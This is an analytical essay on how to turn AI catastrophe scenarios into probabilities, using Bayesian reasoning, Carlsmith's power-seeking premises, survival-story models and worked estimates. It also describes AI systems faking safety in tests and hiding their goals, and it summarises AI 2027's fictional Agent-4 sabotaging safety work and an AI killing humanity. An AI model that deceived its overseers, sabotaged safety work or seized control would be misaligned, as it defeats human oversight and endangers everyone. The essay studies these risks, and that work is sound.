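The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the credence should not change.

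Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. She then learns that a skilled writer has produced a coherent story in which this happens. Skilled writers can do this for most subjects, so she thinks the chance of such a story was 95% if AI will kill everyone by then and 90% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so her estimate should rise to only 5.3%.

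Now suppose capable critics have searched the story for a step that cannot work and found none. She thinks the chance of their finding none was 80% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. The ratio is 2, so the odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, and her credence rises to about 9.5%.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 futures, AI kills everyone in 100. The critics find no broken step in the story in 80 of those 100 futures and in 760 of the other 1,900. Extinction therefore occurs in 80 of the 840 futures where they find no broken step, or 9.5%.

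These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. But once the reader has chosen them, they also determine what she should think if the opposite happens.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her credence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled writer produced a coherent story | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 5.3% |
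| A skilled writer tried and failed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Critics searched hard and found no broken step | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Critics searched hard and found one | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.7% |

A reader who would become more worried if the story survived criticism must become less worried if it didn't. The average of her two possible credences after hearing from the critics, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, is still 5%. So she can't know in advance that examining a scenario will make her more worried. If every scenario she examines makes her more worried, whatever the critics say about it, she is probably responding to something other than the evidence.

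The second ratio is easy to overestimate because critics check whether a story could happen. Every step might be physically feasible and the claim that extinction will happen might still be false, because governments intervene or nobody builds the system. If the critics would find no broken step in 70% of the futures without extinction, instead of 40%, her credence rises to only 5.7%. It also matters who the critics are and how hard they look. A story that withstands a weekend of scrutiny from sympathetic readers is much weaker evidence than one that withstands a year of scrutiny from biologists and generals trying to refute it.

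If the author repairs the story whenever a critic finds a fault, the story's survival is weaker evidence that it is plausible, because a determined author can nearly always add another invention or another careless official.

Reading many stories doesn't help much either. If the reader applied the ratio of 1.06 to each of ten coherent stories, her estimate would rise from 5% to 8.3%. That would be a mistake unless she learned something new from each one. Once she knows that writers can produce such stories, she should expect the tenth to be coherent whether or not AI will kill anyone.

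### Good uses for a scenario

A scenario can refute the claim that there is no way something could happen. The RAND researchers who looked for a conclusive extinction scenario were testing such a claim. *On AI Doom* also presents its takeover story only as a "proof of concept", and its author thinks it would be a mistake to argue at length about any one version.

How much this should change a reader's mind depends on why she was confident before. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI has no workable route to killing everyone, and thinks that if there is a route, the chance that it leads to extinction is 20%. Her credence in extinction is then 2%. If a scenario convinces her that there is a route and changes nothing else, her credence should rise to 20%. A scenario can therefore justify a very large change in someone whose confidence depended entirely on there being no route, but it should hardly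 affect someone who already accepted that there was one and thinks people will block it. A reader whose credence is exactly zero can't raise it under Bayes' rule, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

A scenario can refute the claim that an AI has no way to do something only if it contains the relevant details. A story in which the AI simply "finds a way" leaves them out.

A scenario can also show a reader a path she had not counted. The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland may have learned of one. But whether a new path should raise her total estimate depends on whether she had already allowed for unknown paths. Bostrom includes "something unforeseen" in his list of ways humanity could die out because he thinks it would be foolish to be confident that we have anticipated every significant risk. Suppose a reader's 5% estimate consists of 3% for paths she can name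 and 2% for paths she can't. If she reads about a new path and gives it 1%, she may only need to move that 1% from the second group to the first. If she had made no allowance for unknown paths, her total should go up.

Agar and Vilaça recommend deliberately looking for uncounted paths before deciding how much any of them matters. They compare this to an insurer listing everything that could go wrong on a holiday, including lost luggage and bad weather, before setting a price. They call it "imagination insurance" and want people from many cultures to contribute, because Hollywood has given much of the world the same few stories. Agar describes visiting Tonga in 2019, where people thought about their future in ways entirely unfamiliar to him. They say this is a way to discover threats, and that estimating their probability comes afterwards.

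A scenario is most useful to a forecaster when it exposes steps that people can test. Agar and Vilaça discuss the television series *The Last of Us*, in which climate change allows a *Cordyceps*-type fungus to infect humans and cause a pandemic. The premise suggests checking which animals such fungi infect, and they cite a report that no species in the relevant genus invades fish, amphibians or mammals. There would be good reason to worry more if researchers found infections in mice and linked them to a warming planet.

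They examine Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, in the same way. Skynet launches nuclear missiles, so an AI like it would need the launch codes. Language models learn from text on the internet, and the codes are very unlikely to be on Reddit or Wikipedia, or to be deducible from anything there. This is a fair objection, though it wouldn't apply to an AI that a government had deliberately connected to its nuclear command system. Because the story includes a specific step, people can at least argue about whether an AI could carry it out.

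### Dull catastrophes

Films and novels can distort a reader's estimates even if each story, taken alone, is harmless. Bostrom argues that if our sense of what is realistic comes partly from fiction, we should expect to overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because they feel familiar. He calls this good-story bias. *Good-Story Bias*, by steven0461, Crowley and colleagues, describes it as choosing predictions that sound good as stories when "nature optimizes for no such thing".

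Bostrom suggests that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with nobody to replace it. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of robots, but it would make a less entertaining film. Anyone who suspects that she favors scenarios that make good stories should lower her credence in dramatic ones and raise it in boring ones.

Correcting for the influence of fiction can make people more or less worried overall. Suppose a reader gives a 4% probability to dramatic catastrophes and 1% to dull ones. If she corrects by halving the first figure to 2% and raising the second to 4%, her total rises from 5% to 6%. If she raises the second figure only to 2%, her total falls to 4%. Bostrom says only that the correction may increase the total. His argument starts from a supposition about fiction, and he describes research on risk perception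 as messy and its data on bias as ambiguous.

The bias should make people overestimate the likelihood of robot wars and underestimate that of the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which has no villain, battle or particular day when things go wrong. Fiction may also make people overconfident that humanity would win. Bostrom notes that fiction seems to favour happy endings, with exceptions such as *Dr. Strangelove*. Someone who has seen many films about machines attacking humanity has mostly seen humanity survive, so she may overestimate how likely a robot uprising is and underestimate how likely it is to succeed.

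### Charismatic threats

Agar and Vilaça argue that fiction makes people worry too much about superintelligence. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for people whom others treat as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. Events and animals can have a similar quality. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and much less about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça likewise consider Skynet a charismatic extinction threat and climate change an uncharismatic one.

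The psychologist Elke Weber claims that people have only a "finite pool of worry". If so, worrying more about Skynet leaves less worry for climate change or the next pandemic.

Their most useful distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic causes of a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate change is doing damage faster than expected. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without providing such evidence, as a well-acted film might. They conjecture that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but that part of the increase came from extrinsic causes such as the *Terminator* films.

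If a story's cause is extrinsic, meaning unrelated to whether its scenario will happen, the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 under Bayes' rule. Studios would have made *Terminator 2* whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, so the film's existence isn't evidence either way. Readers can apply this to themselves by asking what they learned from a story.

But the distinction leaves out arguments, which can give a person good reason to change her mind without giving her new evidence about the world. A mathematician who reads a proof should change her mind, even though she has made no observation. Similarly, a reader who had never considered that an economy might stop needing people can learn of that possibility from Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Agar and Vilaça's definitions would count the argument as an extrinsic cause unless "evidence" includes arguments. If it does, a novel containing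 a good argument could be an intrinsic cause.

Agar and Vilaça's conclusion that people may worry too much also needs more support than they give it. To judge whether people worry too much, we would have to know how much worry the threat warrants. Agar and Vilaça say that this would require estimating how likely a superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive, and they write, "We offer no such analysis here." Without that analysis, they can show at most that some of the worry has a bad cause. Suppose the risk warrants ten units of worry and people give it six, two of which come from films. These people worry too little, even though the films influenced them for no good reason. Agar and Vilaça accept this possibility for climate change, where they think a film without new evidence could bring people closer to the right level of concern.

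They provide no data on how much of the worry comes from films, either. Some studies of public opinion test parts of their claim, and the results don't fit it very well. In the online experiments, headlines about catastrophic AI did not distract people from AI's immediate harms, as we might expect if people had a fixed amount of worry. This is only a partial test, because the experiments didn't measure whether people worried less about climate change. In the trial of campaign messages, existential risk mobilised people less than any other theme, which is surprising if it is especially charismatic.

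The scenarios that researchers defend may lack Skynet's charisma. Almost everyone can picture a metal skeleton with a gun, but a loss of control is harder to picture, as Mudd observed. The films could therefore be increasing worry about a machine that nobody expects to build, while adding little worry about scenarios in which people slowly hand over control. They may also make those scenarios easier to dismiss, since a critic only has to mention *Terminator*. Agar and Vilaça don't consider this effect, and their argument doesn't show which effect is larger.

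### Losing to a chess engine

Russell used the chimpanzees to reply to people who treat their failure to imagine an AI's method as evidence that there isn't one. Another reply compares the AI to a modern chess engine. An amateur who plays one can be almost certain that he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could reliably predict the engine's moves, he could play as well as it does.

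Agar and Vilaça similarly compare a superintelligence to a chess grandmaster whose strategies a novice can't understand. They add that the novice can hope to catch up by studying, but people probably couldn't hope to catch up with a superintelligence.

The argument is right that we can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will come about. So failing to picture a method is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose ordinary people would fail to picture one in 90% of the futures in which AI kills everyone and in 95% of the futures in which it doesn't. Someone who starts with a 5% estimate that AI will kill everyone, and who can't picture a method, should lower that estimate only to 4.7%. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative.

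Failure to find a plausible scenario counts for more when people who know the subject have searched hard. RAND's researchers did this for nuclear war, so their failure to find a plausible route to extinction is good evidence against such a route. In van Inwagen's comparison with eyesight, if you see no cow in the next field, there is probably no cow there, but seeing none on a hillside ten miles away tells you very little. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, gave a reason to expect similar limits on imagination. Evolution shaped it, so it may be unable to consider every possible scenario.

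But the amateur's confidence that he will lose depends on facts that have no equivalent for AI. Chess players have ratings calculated from their past games. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points below his opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points, and one rated 800 points below can expect about 1%. Engines have played so many games that people can know how strong they are without understanding their moves. No AI has a record of contests with humanity for control of the world.

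Chess players also start with equal pieces. A decent club player with a full set would beat an engine that had only a king and two pawns, however far ahead it could calculate. An AI that has no army and needs people to keep its power stations running might start in a similar position. Some contests also leave little room for intelligence. Any careful player can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. *On AI Doom* raises a related doubt about how much raw intelligence can achieve when an AI has made very few observations of the outside world.

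Like Russell's reply, the comparison assumes that the superior opponent exists. *On AI Doom* gives a 40% chance that AI will match human professionals at virtually all valuable intellectual work within ten years. If it does, the author gives a 60% chance that AI vastly superior to humans will be reachable within about 15 years. Multiplying these gives 24%, which the author calls "deeply unscientific". On those figures, the chess argument does not apply in about three quarters of futures. In the rest, it applies only if the AI is working against us, which depends on its goals or those of whoever controls it.

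The argument also makes the claim hard to refute, as with the last step of the takeover stories, because a superintelligence could always use some better method. But by Bayes' rule, if finding a convincing method would count in favour of the claim, then failing to find one after a proper search must count against it, at least slightly. Someone who says the method is beyond human understanding can protect the claim from objections to any particular story, but then can't also use such stories as evidence for it.

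Other kinds of evidence could still support or weaken the claim. Researchers can test how much an advantage in intelligence helps when the less intelligent side has most of the resources, and whether AI systems work against the people who run them. The comparison with chess would be much weaker if more capable systems kept failing to beat less capable defenders who controlled the computers and the electricity, and much stronger if they kept winning by methods that the defenders hadn't thought of.

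## Turning scenarios into a probability

A scenario starts to support a forecast once someone assigns probabilities to its steps. The arithmetic is easy, but the resulting estimates range from about 1% to over 90% because people disagree about what a catastrophe requires and how its steps depend on one another.

The procedure has six stages:

1. Fix the outcome and the date. "Extinction by 2036" and "disempowerment by 2070" are different questions.
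2. Look for a base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened among comparable cases.
3. List the paths that could lead to the outcome, and keep something in reserve for paths nobody has thought of.
4. Break each path into steps, and estimate each step supposing that all the earlier ones have happened.
5. Multiply the steps along each path, then combine the paths.
6. Change the inputs and see how far the answer moves.

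### What a base rate can supply

Nobody can count past human extinctions, but we do know roughly how long humans have survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. If the extinction rate μ is the same every year, then

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

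*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so a higher risk than that is unlikely but possible. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

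Only survivors can do this calculation, so the risk could look low to them even if it was high and their ancestors were very lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias with several models. If the risk had been high, most of the lucky species that developed science would have done so quickly, and would look back on a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low risk, unless science always takes nearly 200,000 years or longer to develop, which they find implausible. In their simplest model, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

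Even at the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, the risk over ten years is about 0.07%. Hubinger's 10% is about 140 times as large, so nearly all of it would have to come from something our ancestors never faced. The survival record can't be used to check his estimate, because it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit.

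By the same formula, a short record rules out little. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard excludes only an extinction risk above about 2.8% a year. The nearly four years since ChatGPT came out exclude only a risk above about 45% a year, and there is no record for superintelligence.

A forecaster could use a different set of comparable cases, but the estimate would then depend largely on which cases were chosen. Our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, which is a bad precedent if advanced AI is like a new species. If AI is more like a new technology, the precedent is good, because people have invented thousands of technologies and survived them all. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) finds the comparison to a new species suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees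 are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

Base rates are more useful for forecasting coups than extinction, because there have been hundreds of coup attempts and about half succeeded. For extinction, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step that would lead to it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this for one path, in which misaligned AI systems seek power over humans. He considered the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Permanent disempowerment can count as one even if nobody dies.

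His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with more power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| Premise | Probability, supposing the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
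|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
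| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is his forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He thinks the second premise is likely because planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks that people want AI to do. The premise could be false if collections of specialised tools can do those tasks just as well.

He finds the third premise much harder to judge. Developers select systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, so a system might behave well in tests and badly later. But training hard against visible power-seeking may help a lot, and tests should catch many problems before release. Developers also have to worry about lawsuits and regulation. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being released and nobody caught it.

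If the first three premises are true, Carlsmith expects less responsible companies to use such systems anyway and to pressure the rest. His main reason for doubting the fourth premise is that the world would probably see smaller failures first and might respond to them. The fifth premise requires a far bigger disaster than the fourth, whose trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People might fix the problem after a loss that large. The sixth premise would be false if the AI systems that took over happened to create a good future.

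Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as if scientists build APS systems out of curiosity even though nobody has a strong incentive to. His figure doesn't include AI-enabled dictatorship, in which people use obedient AI to seize power.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other four numbers is enough to bring the estimate to 9.9%.

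Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on his numbers. Low estimates for every premise gave him a probability of about 1%, and high ones gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, which would make his number too high. He admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

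### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps together usually get an answer that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman quotes and replies to Yudkowsky's argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him about an even chance at each, which makes about 2%. Trump won. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the later stages as if he would still believe what he believed in August. But surviving the first four stages would show that Silver had misjudged the voters, so Trump's chances at the fifth would be much better than even. If each success had raised Trump's chance at the next stage, from 50% to 60%,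 70%, 80%, 90% and finally 95%, the answer would have been about 14%. One nomination can't show which number was right, since 2% events do happen, but the error is easy to make. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should assume the earlier stages have happened don't change their minds enough, because supposing that something surprising has happened affects them less than seeing it happen.

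People also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an argument has ten steps and each deserves a probability of 97%, which multiplies out to 74%. A cautious reader who gives each step 80% gets 11%, even though 80% looks reasonable for any single step. A sceptic can therefore lower the result just by listing more steps.

The last problem is that a chain leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome, or even the same step. One step might be that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, comes to outperform humans. MIRI, the institute that Soares leads, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that an AGI able to do science and engineering could do this quickly through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. An estimate that counted only speed would be too low.

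Multiplication is still valid, and the rule for two events extends to any number. If an outcome really needs ten uncertain things to happen, it is improbable, and plans with many steps often fail for this reason.

Yudkowsky's other example was a post in which Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replies that he estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he knows of no other serious route to revival. He also wanted the estimate to be high, because he would then have signed up. In his experience, businesses predict how many people will become customers much better by multiplying the rates at each stage than by guessing the total. But a business can measure those rates from its past customers, and there is no comparable record of AI projects that shows how often they end in a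 takeover. Kaufman agrees that it is really hard to imagine the earlier steps as having happened, and he takes such predictions less seriously because of it.

Carlsmith knew about these problems. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he answered that not splitting a claim into premises can also mislead, by hiding how many conditions the claim depends on. He also redid his estimate with three premises instead of six, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

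The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a good reason to check the probability given to each premise in a long chain, but not to reject the final estimate just because it is low. A critic of Carlsmith's 5% estimate should be able to say which premise he gave too low a probability or which path he left out.

### Adding up the paths

Suppose a reader has found five paths to extinction and gives each a probability of 2%. If the paths are independent, the chance that humanity avoids all five is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of extinction is 9.6%. This is slightly less than the sum of 10%, which counts futures with two catastrophes twice.

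Paths to an AI catastrophe probably aren't independent, since many of them need the same things to go wrong. The total probability therefore depends on how much the paths have in common, even though the probability of each path is still 2%.

| How the five paths are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% |
| Independent | 9.6% |
| All need a condition that has a 20% chance | 8.2% |
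| All need a condition that has a 4% chance | 3.9% |
| All happen together or not at all | 2% |

In the third row, the condition might be that AI systems learn to hide their goals from inspectors. There is a 20% chance that they do, and none of the paths can happen otherwise. If the condition holds, each path has a 10% chance, and the chance that at least one happens is 41%. The overall chance that at least one happens is therefore 20% of 41%, or 8.2%.

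Shared causes therefore make a chain of steps more likely than it looks, because one failure makes the next more likely. But they also make the combined probability of a list of paths lower than it seems, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the same few futures.

Making one path less likely can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies could make an engineered pandemic less likely but a coup more likely. If a law halves a 2% risk of a pandemic and doubles a 2% risk of permanent dictatorship, their sum rises from 4% to 5%. A forecaster who adjusted only the pandemic estimate would wrongly conclude that the law had lowered the overall risk.

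*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding up paths has its own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are 20 independent paths, each with a true probability of 0.2%. Their combined probability is 3.9%. Few people would object to rounding each up to 1%, but that would raise the total to 18%. Tetlock's Canadian scenarios showed that even experts make this kind of error when an outcome is split into many parts. The post notes that people rarely do this sum explicitly. More often they just say that things could go wrong in many ways, which leaves no numbers to check.

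### Does survival need one success or many?

The best-known argument of this kind is Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He wrote it because people kept telling him that he seemed to think catastrophe required an unlikely series of events, whereas he thinks survival does. He puts the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90%, not counting misuse of AI.

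He lists many things that have to go right. A leading AI company must have enough time to make its system safe, which probably requires either a lead of several years or very cautious rivals. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the technology must not leak. If there were 15 independent requirements and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 3.5%.

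Soares sees that this looks like his own side's fallacy in reverse, and he concedes that the requirements are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. But he thinks the correlation mostly works against us, and he points to the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence that the world is bad at all of these things at once. He says his confidence would collapse if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

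A commenter, titotal, objected that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. In the board game Go, he said, only a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. The comparison is limited because Go, like chess, gives both players an equal start. Titotal is right that the assumption needs its own probability. If that probability were 50%, Soares's 90% would fall to 45%.

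*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint about Carlsmith. It argues that asking how the world might avoid a catastrophe biases people towards low estimates, and that they should instead ask how the world could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Getting to 2070 without a catastrophe is easier than ensuring that one never happens. But someone who asks for the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 is asking only about the first.

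In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival but structure their argument differently. They think humanity has four main ways to survive, any one of which would be enough.

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and even millions of merely human-level systems could be a threat |
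| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country has to join, although each would gain by carrying on |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and humans compete for scarce resources, and humans plan to control the AI |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI systems that want to destroy humanity | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards have to be |

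They use "destruction" to mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. They also consider the next few thousand years, which makes the two plateaus much harder to believe in. A thirty-year ban might be enough for someone worried about 2050, but over thousands of years it only delays the problem.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so p(doom) is the four chances of failure multiplied together. Each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate p(doom) this way for several imaginary people.

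| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The four middle columns give each story's chance of success. The pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the figure of 6,561 to the chance of survival, which is only about three times higher for the strong optimist. They also make a small error about someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, putting the low end of her p(doom) at 24% when the range is 32% to 81%.

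They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep p(doom) below 5%, she must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. They think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable.

Making optimists say how humanity survives is useful, but the calculation doesn't show that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who finds 80% and 80% reasonable gets 4%, so the argument depends on whether those numbers are reasonable. It also depends on the number of stories. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth way to survive and gave it 50%, her p(doom) would halve to 3.1%.

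The disagreement with Soares is mostly about whether one success is enough to save humanity. If four things each have an independent 50% chance of going right, p(doom) is 6.25% when any one success is enough and 93.75% when all four are needed. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of each success and still reach very different estimates of p(doom).

Both structures seem right in places. If a worldwide ban holds, it doesn't matter whether anyone has solved alignment. But the alignment story needs many things to go right, and most of the items on Soares's list are among them. He accepts that some of his requirements can substitute for one another, and that humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether. Someone who shares his pessimism might give alignment and oversight a 5% chance each, but each plateau 20%. Her p(doom) would be 58%, which is very high but well below his.

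A reader who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right about the world should average their estimates of 0.01% and 65.6%, which gives a p(doom) of 33%. Each of the four stories, taken separately, then has a 50% chance of failing, but multiplying those chances gives 6.25%, which is about five times too small because the failures are not independent. If the first story fails, she should be 90% sure that she is in the pessimist's world, which raises the second story's chance of failing from 50% to 82%. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Trump.

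### Two worked estimates

The numbers in the next two tables are invented to show the arithmetic. In the first outcome, by the end of 2036, the leader of one particular established democracy uses AI-run forces to seize or keep power illegally and holds it for at least a year.

| Step, supposing the earlier ones have happened | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The armed forces rely on AI systems enough for a small group to take the capital with them | 30% | 40% | 50% |
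| The systems obey the leader without any working check on whether orders are lawful | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| A leader tries it | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| The attempt succeeds at first | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| The leader is still in power a year later | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **Result** | **0.10%** | **0.36%** | **1.0%** |

No step's probability differs by more than 20 percentage points between the low and high columns, but the final probability differs tenfold. Two people could find each other's numbers sensible at every step and still disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

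The result is for one country. With 20 such countries and the middle numbers, the chance of at least one coup would be 7% if the countries' outcomes were independent. The chance would be 5.5% if the countries all bought similar systems with similar specifications, so that the first two steps happened in all of them or in none.

The second outcome is that a misaligned AI has caused the death of all humans by the end of 2036. The path to it therefore needs a separate step in which any survivors also die. *Extinction of the human species* points out that people must also fail to learn about the threat or fail to respond in time.

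| Step, supposing the earlier ones have happened | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI that could defeat human defences | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| It has goals its developers didn't intend, and they run it anyway | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| It escapes human control, and people fail to regain it | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| It kills most people, by whatever method | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The remaining people die too, before the deadline | 30% | 40% | 50% |
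| **Result** | **0.32%** | **1.3%** | **3.8%** |

The middle column differs from the others by ten percentage points at every step, and the high answer is almost twelve times the low one. If the reader thinks the three columns are equally likely, her estimate should be their average, 1.8%, which is higher than the middle column's answer. Carlsmith did something similar, sampling his inputs at random from ranges. That narrowed the spread of his answers, but he noted that it missed some of the correlations between the inputs. Someone who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about all of them.

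This is also only one path, so the result isn't her total credence in extinction by 2036.

When probabilities are multiplied, changing one step by some proportion changes the result by the same proportion. Raising a step from 10% to 12% has the same effect as raising another from 50% to 60%, so small probabilities need the most care. In the coup table, the step that most needs investigation is the third, the chance of an attempt. If a reader can't say whether it is 2% or 20%, that step alone makes her answer uncertain by a factor of ten. She can start with the record of past coups, although AI could make attempts more common. There is no such record for any step of the extinction path, but she can learn something about the second and third steps from tests of existing AI systems.

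## Checking the steps of a scenario against events

Nobody can yet check most stories of AI catastrophe, because they give no dates or begin with technology that doesn't exist. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is an exception. It gives dates and numbers for events that were due to start within months, so people can now compare its first eighteen months with what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

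### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Companies release AI agents that are impressive but unreliable |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best human engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it |
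| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work |
| October 2027 | Someone leaks the team's warning to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 |

In the "race" ending by AI Futures Project, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they come to depend on it. It then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries let AI manage huge new robot factories. In 2029 they agree to replace their systems with a joint one, which secretly carries out a bargain between the two AIs. In mid-2030 the joint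 system releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Unlike most of the earlier stories, this one explains what happens to the people who hide.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explains that in the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the company then switches to a safer way of building AI, and its next systems turn out to be aligned, although it had only a few months to test them. He says the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which the world spent longer on the problem, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Even the slowdown ending leaves the danger of dictatorship, because it starts with the same few people in control of the strongest AI.

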